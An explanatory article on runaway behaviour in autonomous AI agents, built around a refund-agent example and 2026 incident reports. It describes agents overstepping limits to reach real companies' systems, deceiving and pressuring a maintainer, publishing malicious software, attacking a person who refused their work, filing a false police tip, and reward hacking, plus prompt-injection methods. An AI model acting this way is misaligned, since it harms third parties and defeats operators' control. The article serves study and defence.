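# Runaway behaviour in autonomous AI systems and how security gaps can amplify it

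## What runaway behaviour means in an autonomous AI system

An autonomous AI system, or agent, is an AI model that uses tools or machinery to carry out a series of actions it chooses, without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look for security flaws, and similar systems steer vehicles and robots. An agent runs away when it keeps acting outside the limits its operators have set, quickly or on a large scale, and its overseers are not stopping it. Incidents such as the July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, have made this a practical problem.

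Security matters because an agent can only do damage through the access it has. A security gap is a missing, misconfigured or defective control that gives a system or an attacker an ability nobody meant to grant. Such a gap can trigger runaway behaviour or turn a small fault into a large one.

### One cycle of an agent

Imagine an online shop that uses an agent to process refund requests. The agent's model, in this case a large language model, runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. Each cycle begins with observation, when the harness gathers the shop's standing instructions, a customer's email and the order record into one block of text. The model uses this text to produce a next step, such as a request to refund £40. The harness checks the request against any limits it has and passes it to a tool, a small program that connects to the payment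 service. The tool presents a credential, such as a password or digital key, and the payment service issues the refund. The harness adds the service's reply to the text, and the next cycle starts from the updated text.

The remaining two parts are memory and the environment. Memory carries notes from one cycle to the next, sometimes across days. The environment is everything the system reaches through its tools, including the inbox, the order database, the bank and the customers.

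Researchers divide the agent in slightly different ways. In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list four components: perception, a "brain" that reasons and plans, memory, and action through tools. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) call the harness "scaffolding" and sort an agent's errors by the stage of the cycle in which they occur: observing, understanding, deciding or acting. One of their examples is a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding never shows it all the error messages. The model itself may have no fault in that case, so anyone who examined only the model would miss the cause.

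An agent's mistakes differ from a chatbot's because the agent has tools. If a chatbot wrongly states that a parcel has come back, a person may or may not act on the error, but when the refund agent makes the same mistake, it pays out £40. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a step from thinking wrongly to acting wrongly, and their examples include altered files and unauthorised transfers. The loop then makes things worse because the agent treats the consequences of the mistake as facts when it starts the next cycle.

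The payment service accepts a valid credential without checking whether the refund was sensible. The agent's permissions and connections determine what it can affect. Everything it can affect, including indirectly through other services, is usually called the agent's reach.

### Three ways for the same agent to run away

A single wrong refund is an error, but it becomes runaway behaviour if the agent keeps issuing wrong refunds and nobody is stopping it. Deliberate misuse by an authorised user is separate from both. If the shop's manager tells the agent to refund her friends, the agent is following someone entitled to direct it, and the remedy is the same as for any other dishonest manager.

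Suppose the shop allows the agent to refund only orders that the warehouse has marked as returned. The agent could break this rule in three ways.

The first is a fault. The payment service slows down, the harness records each slow reply as a failure, and the agent sends the same refund again. Customers receive their money five or six times. The agent is still working on the right orders, but it is caught in an unintended loop.

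Or the agent may pursue its task past the task's limits. The shop has told it to clear the backlog by Friday, but most of the backlog is orders that the warehouse has not yet marked as returned. The agent's credential also lets it edit order records, which is a security gap because it never needed that access to issue refunds. So the agent marks the orders as returned itself and pays the refunds.

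The last route is direction by an attacker. An outsider emails the shop text that the agent treats as an instruction, and the agent starts sending refunds to the outsider's account. This is hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of what a running system does. An attacker might instead tamper with the system by making an unauthorised change to its model, memory, tools, settings, software or sensors.

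The shop's bank statement would look much the same in all three cases, but each needs a different repair. Real incidents also often have more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that leaks a user's data after reading a malicious web page. The page and weak input checking are both causes, and different people can fix each one.

### No hidden motive needed

None of these routes requires the agent to have a secret aim of its own. The best-documented public example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst sequence,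 an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

According to AISI, the agent did these things to complete its task, which was to solve the challenge. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, and the deception was a by-product. AISI presents this interpretation with caution because its analysts cannot yet tell when the agent registered that its actions were real. But the explanation does not require any further motive. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* similarly concludes that the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of the same summer pursued the objectives people had given them, in environments that contained them less reliably than expected.

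The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks the agents in AISI's tests did not break any limits. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had not specifically told them to avoid manipulating people. After reading the prompt that AISI had published, Schneier (2026) judged in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules. He calls this "genie behavior", while AISI calls it "unsanctioned".

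Schneier is right about the wording, but a definition of runaway behaviour also has to cover unwritten limits that any competent operator would take for granted, such as leaving strangers' software alone. If only written rules counted, any excess that a careless prompt failed to forbid would count as permitted. The loophole still matters in practice because software can enforce a limit only after somebody has written it down.

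### "Rogue" agents and "loss of control"

Much of the writing on this subject uses one of two other terms, neither of which has a settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" from governments and researchers and found that they disagree on basic points, including whether the loss must be permanent. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define the term by what the operator can still do.

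The term "rogue" is no more clearly defined. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers "rogue deployments" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has an entry for "rogue agents" in the list introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). If the shop's refund agent overpaid for an hour, by any of the three routes, before staff cut it off, whether it had gone rogue would depend on the definition used.

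| Term and source | What has to be true | Does the refund agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably, since nobody was reliably directing it |
| Loss of control, Singapore Consensus (an international statement on research priorities) | Advanced AI operates outside human control, with no clear path back | No |
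| Loss-of-control scenario, US Senate bill of 2025 | Any of several conditions, among them operating beyond the intended scope | Yes |
| Loss of control, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcomes | No, because staff could still cut it off |
| Rogue deployment, METR | Agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission | No, because the shop started it |
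| Rogue agent, Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Misalignment, concealment and self-directed action | On the second route, perhaps |

Descriptions of the OWASP entry on rogue agents differ. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the hijacking of an agent's goals as a separate risk, which suggests that a rogue agent is one that no outsider is directing. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the same entry as covering both compromised and misaligned agents.

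Concealment is a poor test of runaway behaviour in any case. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each incident separately for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. The two often occur together, in 25 of the listed incidents. But an agent can also exceed its limits openly, as in the refund loop, which the log would record accurately.

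The ideas also differ in scale. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only at great cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They draw the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, adapting a US government threshold for a national-level event. From 130 works they extracted 12 scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and the lowest estimate was $30 billion. Most runaway agents that a business has to worry about would cause far less damage than that, and the literature has the fewest worked examples at that smaller scale. A runaway agent could still grow into something worse, and an operator who waits for an event that meets the stricter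 definitions will respond much too late.

### A simple model of the harm

A rough formula shows what an operator has to work with:

**Harm = the lesser of (total reach) and (harmful actions per minute × harm per action × time to stop)**

Total reach here means the value of everything the agent could damage. Time to stop is the time from the first out-of-bounds action until the system can no longer act, including noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it.

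Suppose the refund agent takes 120 actions a minute, counting every look-up and message, and 5% of them, or six a minute, are harmful. If stopping it takes ten minutes, it completes 60 harmful actions. At £40 each, the shop loses £2,400. If the refund account started with £20,000, it still holds £17,600.

Ten minutes may be too low an estimate of the time needed to stop an agent. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported on an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox. In two and a half hours, the refund agent would attempt 900 bad refunds worth £36,000, but the loss would be limited to the £20,000 in the account, which would run out after about 83 minutes.

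In AISI's case, the time to stop was more than two days, and nearly all of it was detection. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, the security alert came on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that this is the general pattern, and that the ability to detect loss of control lags behind what the models can do. AISI was fortunate in the other terms of the formula, because the rate was low, at nineteen actions over several days, and the most serious attempts failed.

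If the refund agent's credential also allowed it to delete the order database, and the shop had no backup, the first deletion could cause harm equal to the agent's total reach. With a harmful action every ten seconds on average, cutting the time to stop from ten minutes to one would then probably save nothing. Stix and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to make no changes, and Ezell and colleagues mention an agent whose modifications left a user's computer unusable. Because a fast stop doesn't protect against that kind of action, the shop has to remove the permission or keep a backup that the agent cannot touch.

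The formula uses averages, but real harm is uneven, with some incidents far larger than others. It also treats reach as fixed, although an agent may gain new access as it runs. In AISI's tests, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Finally, the formula assumes that the damage ends when the agent stops. Stix and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of halting an AI system from the difficulty of interrupting the harmful process it has started. Malicious code in a public project, for example, would keep spreading long after the agent that wrote it had stopped. An estimate of reach therefore has to include any process the agent can start.

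### Four ideas from security

Security engineers already have names for the main ways to reduce these quantities. Least privilege means granting only the permissions the current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Outbound network control restricts which outside systems a program may contact. Defence in depth, or layered controls, means arranging several controls so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

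People often conflate the second and third, and AISI's incident shows why they should not. The sandbox around AISI's own systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. The agents reached strangers through an internet connection that AISI had deliberately opened so that they could download tools. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were also switched off, and there was no monitoring built to watch the tests as they ran. The only remaining safeguard for a public software project was a maintainer who read the code and rejected it. AISI describes the margin in several of the cases as narrow.

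## Finding what could push the system past its task without an attacker

No attacker was involved when the refund agent marked orders as returned to clear its backlog, or when the agents in AISI's tests misbehaved. Operators can anticipate such behaviour by looking for four conditions that make it more likely: a blocked task, training that rewarded shortcuts, a false belief about the agent's surroundings, and long persistence after failure.

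If a task is blocked or impossible, no permitted action will finish it, so any action that still looks like progress is outside the limits. A model that scored well in training by getting around the rules of its practice tasks is more likely to do the same on real tasks. A false belief, such as that a live database is a test copy, makes a harmful action look harmless. Persistence gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each action had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going out of bounds, the chance of this happening at least once would be 2% in a run of 20 actions and 86% in a run of 2,000.

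The most detailed public record of these conditions comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

### Six runs that reached real companies

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model reached the internet and then gained access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

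All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without the usual filters against cyber misuse because the purpose was to measure what they could do.

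The three models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real.

| Model | Runs | Effect on real systems | Reaction to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials taken from one of them | Considered that the internet might be real, then argued itself back to a simulation |
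| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When automated security scanners began installing its software, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

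The failures occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but they were clustered. All six took place in one partner's misconfigured environments, and four were repeats of a single exercise in which the fictional company shared its name with a real one. An operator who runs a flawed set-up many times should therefore expect many failures, even though the overall rate is low.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

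Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. There was a reasonable case for this, since the models had not broken out of anything, the prompt had misinformed them, and they pursued only the flag they were told to find. The most recent of the three models had also stopped unprompted. Anthropic found the pattern somewhat encouraging but warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

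A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) again cited the operational failure and added two faults in the models themselves. One was motivated reasoning. The models may have interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

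In an alignment assessment on 9 September, Anthropic went further and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. By then staff had also found a fourth incident, from January, which the July search had missed. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

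Experiments on the transcripts had changed the company's mind. Staff showed fresh copies of the same model the tool results Mythos 5 had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about 1% of the time. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but the context of the run had biased its reading.

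Staff then tested whether the belief affected the model's behaviour. They edited the transcript to strengthen the evidence that the internet was real and re-ran the model from a point just before it committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted out of bounds hardly changed, at roughly 45%. It abandoned its original route only when the tool's output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

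Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded to information about whether access was allowed. It had already identified the company as real, so extra proof of that had almost no effect, and it still engaged with the company's site in about two-thirds of reruns. When staff inserted a banner saying that access was not permitted, the figure fell to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was read-only. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the figure to zero.

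It now looks like luck that the research model backed off. When staff re-ran it from the moment it recognised the company's name, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, but it did so every time if they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real.

These reruns are imperfect evidence because they start from transcripts already full of bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it, and because Anthropic relied on other models to grade the results. Even so, the later explanation is better supported than the first. The false statement in the prompt did contribute, but correcting it might not have stopped Mythos 5. The operational failure also matters, because Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

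### Blocked tasks and long runs

Three of the four incidents began with an unplanned obstacle. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its permitted target without finding the flag before it came across the real company. The research model lost its target midway because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. OpenAI's evaluation in the Hugging Face incident also included impossible tasks.

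A working way to quit the task might have prevented some of this. In one set of reruns, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. When rerun from the point where it found that its target was down, the model quit within four turns every time. When rerun from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option to quit is evidently most useful before the agent has started on another course of action.

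Instructions also have less effect as a run goes on. Staff inserted a reminder into Mythos 5's transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read before acting, it stopped in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. This is probably because, after a few hours of cycles, most of what the model reads is a record of itself carrying out the plan.

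The model's answers to questions drifted in the same way. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the software, more than a thousand actions later. An operator who questions an agent only late in a run may therefore get a less accurate answer than one who asks early.

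Persistence that looks merely foolish can also be a risk. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of material on an earlier Claude model, Mythos Preview, describes how the model responded to a broken tool that returned no output. It made 847 attempts in a row, with increasingly exotic workarounds, and wrote in one of its comments that this was getting desperate. Such persistence wastes computing time in a sandbox, but when the model has real credentials, each new workaround could take it out of bounds.

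The obstacle can also be a person's refusal. Anthropic (2026) describes how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind. Refusals by people are among the most common obstacles an agent meets, so any test should include them.

### Training that rewarded shortcuts

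Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many practice tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The grader can't check everything, so a model may find a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Training then strengthens that behaviour too. This is called reward hacking, and the practice tasks that allow it are called hackable environments.

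Such shortcuts are easy to overlook because the scores look good. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, audited runs of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a benchmark in which agents repair real software. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked the sources of those fixes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

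A habit learned on practice tasks matters for runaway behaviour if it carries over to other situations. Anthropic saw a mild case in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, apparently because other tasks did have one. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. OpenAI calls the general pattern "reward-seeking", in which a model infers what its grader will reward and acts on that inference.

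Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, made an excuse for ignoring it and then acted against it. A few per cent of episodes qualified, and the most common excuse, at 42% of these, was that the tests wouldn't check. In about one episode in 4,000, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless or dishonest behaviour as acceptable. Many of those episodes came from flawed tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The later capture-the-flag exercises similarly combined an impossible task with the thought that nothing was real. However, Anthropic didn't find that training had made these excuses more frequent, and it could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

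### The experiment with 80 hackable environments

To find out how far shortcuts can spread, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on them, as Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger describe in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). The researchers trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 environments from the company's real training stock. Each environment had either been exploited by a model in a real training run or been found hackable by reviewers. They called the trained model Hacker-Opus. For comparison, they kept the version from before this training, and Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity tests on several of its public models.

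The tests were simulations in which another language model supplied the result of every tool call. In one based on the AISI incident, Hacker-Opus attacked outside infrastructure despite being told that the internet was real and that nothing outside the exercise was in scope. It did so even after describing the infrastructure as real. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, it stole credentials, tried to get the answer key and tried to take over the grader. In other tests it tampered with its own reward, tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave advice on biological weapons because a grader seemed likely to reward it. The version of the model from before the training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

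Anthropic later reported results from a simplified version of the Hugging Face scenario. One model, a variant of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack, attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. Eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, never attacked it.

The comparison with the untrained version is the strongest part of the design, because the two models differ only in the added training. It shows that training heavily on hackable tasks can produce this behaviour, at least in simulation. It is much less clear how little of this training would be enough. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so ordinary training contains some of the same material in a smaller proportion. The company hypothesises that such flaws contributed to the July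 incidents, but does not consider them the only cause.

Hacker-Opus was also harder to recognise as unsafe than its record suggests. Qi and colleagues found that it appeared well behaved whenever a test lacked a clear grader or a way to earn a reward through misconduct. They found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. An operator who tried it on a few normal tasks could easily conclude that it was safe.

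Researchers elsewhere have had mixed results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that learned exploits can transfer to other tasks in "structured but limited ways", sometimes while scores on standard measures hold steady or improve. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an OpenAI finding that a model trained by reinforcement learning showed no misaligned behaviour on part of an earlier Anthropic test set. This is weak counter-evidence because the model had done very little successful reward hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI took up the same 2025 Anthropic work in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* and released their code and models so that others can check their work. The safest conclusion is that rewarded shortcuts raise the risk, but nobody can yet predict by how much for a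 particular model.

Simulations are also limited because a model may correctly conclude that it is in one, which seems to make harmful actions more likely. Anthropic built a capture-the-flag scenario with no permitted solution and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs, against 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages probably overstate what a fixed test would show. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will misbehave in real use.

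### The autumn disclosures

The incidents described so far come from tests in which someone had asked a model to break into something, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed cases from other kinds of work.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents.

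One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was following an instruction to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police said their system had flagged the tip as spam and nobody had investigated it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their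 reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

This result did not require an obstacle. The brief asked for made-up activity on live websites and relied on a list of prohibitions to keep it harmless, but the list had a gap. A longer list would have helped, but explicit prohibitions do not always work. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) describes another case from the same disclosure, in which an agent submitted a federal government form that it had been explicitly instructed not to submit. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, a measure that does not depend on how instructions are worded.

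Two weeks earlier, on 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted images belonging to ChatGPT users online in 53 cases. It was unclear whether 53 was the number of images or of users. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), the users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and the images had passed through a filter meant to disconnect them from their owners. OpenAI said that the links to the images were not public and that most of the images had since been taken down. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the company had disclosed dozens of incidents involving outside organisations at the same time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that these included reading US Census data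 with public keys and reposting data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that OpenAI had paused training and expected its review to take months.

An agent can make such an upload only if it can access both the images and outside websites. Either kind of access may be reasonable alone. The filter reduced the harm by removing the owner's identity, but the picture could still show a face or a document.

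### Checking a task before the agent starts

Operators usually can't inspect how a model was trained, but they control the task, the wording of the brief, the amount of effort and the response to failure, and they can check each before deployment.

The first question is whether the task can be finished. Anthropic now asks the partners who test its unreleased models to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents whose target is offline often look for another way. For a business, the simplest check is to have a person complete a sample of the work using only the agent's permissions. The check should also cover the full length of the run, since the research model's target worked until its 24 hours were up. Real workloads will always contain some items that nobody can complete, so the brief needs a definition of "finished" that includes them.

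The brief should also state limits as instructions. Anthropic's guidance to partners contrasts "You should not access the internet" with "You do not have internet access". The first applies whether the connection is open or closed. The second is a claim about the environment, and if it is false, the agent may explain away evidence against it, or discover the truth and have no rule to follow. Opus 4.7's reaction to the operator's note supports this advice. The fading effect of reminders on Mythos 5 suggests that the harness should repeat the limits at the end of each cycle's text instead of stating them once at the beginning. But even a reminder in the best position failed in one rerun out of ten, so the system also needs controls that don't depend on wording.

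A cap on effort belongs in the harness, outside the model's control, and can limit the number of actions, the running time, the spending or the consecutive failures. In the transcripts that Anthropic analysed in depth, Opus 4.7 found the real company after about 1,800 actions, Mythos 5 published its software at about 1,400, and the research model began breaking into its target's neighbours at about 770. A cap of 700 actions would have ended all three runs before those points, although Mythos 5 had by then already tried to obtain a phone number and money from real services. The figure of 700 is also chosen with hindsight. In practice, developers can measure how many actions successful runs need and set the cap somewhat above the longest.

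Finally, the operator should deliberately block the agent and see what it does. In a sandbox with imitation services, staff can remove a file it needs, refuse a permission, make a tool return nothing or have a colleague reject its work. The agent passes only if it stops and reports the problem. Staff should also try the exit themselves, since an early version of Opus 4.6 had one that didn't work. They should repeat the tests many times because these failures are occasional. Even if 100 independent runs produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. An agent may also behave differently if it thinks the services are fake, so a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one.

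The refund agent shows how this works in practice. Suppose the backlog contains 500 orders, of which the warehouse has marked 180 as returned, and the shop's first brief reads:

> This is a test copy of the order system, and you cannot change order records. Clear the refund backlog by Friday. Keep trying until it is empty.

The system is in fact live, and the agent's credential does let it edit records, so both statements in the first sentence are false. The agent cannot properly refund 320 of the orders, which makes an empty backlog impossible. The last sentence then tells it to persist. A better brief would be:

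> Refund the orders in this backlog that the warehouse has marked as returned. Do not edit order records. Put every other order on the list for staff, with the reason. The job is finished when each order is either refunded or on the list. If a tool fails three times in a row, stop and report it. A long list is an acceptable result.

The agent can now finish all 500 orders without breaking a rule. If each order takes about four actions, a normal run takes about 2,000, and the shop might set the harness to stop at 2,500 actions or 180 refunds, whichever comes first. Before the agent goes live, staff test it on a batch of fake orders with no return marks. It should list every order for staff, issue no refunds and edit no records. If it changes even one record, the shop should not deploy it with a credential that can edit records.

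## Finding how an attacker could hijack or tamper with the system

A refund agent could pass every blocked-task test and still send the shop's money to an attacker who chose its task. The attacker can choose the task by hijacking the agent while it runs or by tampering with one of its parts beforehand.

To break into ordinary software, an intruder usually has to find a defect, write code that exploits it, and then work out where the valuable data is and how to reach it. With an agent, the attacker may only have to supply a goal. The agent already has access through the credentials its operator gave it, and it works at machine speed. If something blocks the attacker's goal, the agent may also look for a way round, as Anthropic's models did when they could not find their flag.

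Some attempts need no technical skill. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a small game bot whose owner uses a coding agent to build features that users request. One user requested a new command that would also award that user a million points, and told the agent to hide this from reviewers. The request was in plain English and exploited no software defect. It would work on any agent that treats a user's request as a specification.

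### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a trusted program a confused deputy when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from an incident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The programmer Norm Hardy described the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, kept usage statistics in a protected folder, so staff had given it permission to write there. The folder also held the company's billing file. Users could choose which file received the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

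Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was first written, and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler permission to write to that folder. From then on, the compiler acted with authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to keep the two apart. Hardy's remedy was to tie the permission to the request, so that a user who names a file must also hand over the right to write to it.

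Agents have the same problem, but it is harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares them with websites open to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can reliably prevent that attack because a database can keep commands and data separate. But a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there may never be a complete fix.

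To estimate the worst case, David C suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. The refund agent reads email from anyone and can pay out of an account holding £20,000. Until something outside the model limits those payments, the shop should assume that anyone with the agent's email address can spend the £20,000.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can reach an agent by several routes, and checking one reveals little about the others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the component under attack and by how long the attack takes to take effect. Chu argues that a control on one component cannot detect an attack confined to another. For instance, a filter that reads incoming email will not detect an altered model.

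Prompt injection needs the least access of any route. The attacker places text in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent treats it as an instruction. This changes only the text of the current run, not the system itself, so the influence normally ends with the run, although any payment the agent made remains. The most useful sign is a log showing that the agent departed from its task soon after reading a particular document.

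A person who opens that document may see nothing wrong. GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code, lets writers include text that it does not display, but an agent that reads the raw version receives it. Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for such hidden text and found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items.

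| What the attacker wanted | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Steal the agent's credentials or other secrets | 19 |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 |
| Make the agent give a false verdict, such as passing a check | 8 |

Attackers choose their targets, so the average rate is a poor guide to any particular operator's risk. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project was running, and four targeted a single Google project. In nine cases the attacker named the agent's tools or output fields, and so must have read how the project set it up. The side jobs were less varied than their number suggests, because one account planted the same bait in 11 of its own projects.

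These are real attempts, but Nakibly and Babo did not establish how many succeeded on the live site, and most of the attacks failed when replayed offline. Some may also be security research, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. A project still cannot safely ignore those six, because the same services can receive real passwords.

Many hidden instructions on the wider web serve purposes other than theft. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed about 15,300 injections, and their common purposes included protecting content from AI systems, identifying bots and improving a company's reputation. Most came from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, where the site's own operator had written about 81% of the injections. However, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*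 (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found pages with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### Poisoned memory

If an attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory, the agent will later read it as part of its own records. The note stays there until somebody deletes it, so restarting the agent doesn't remove it.

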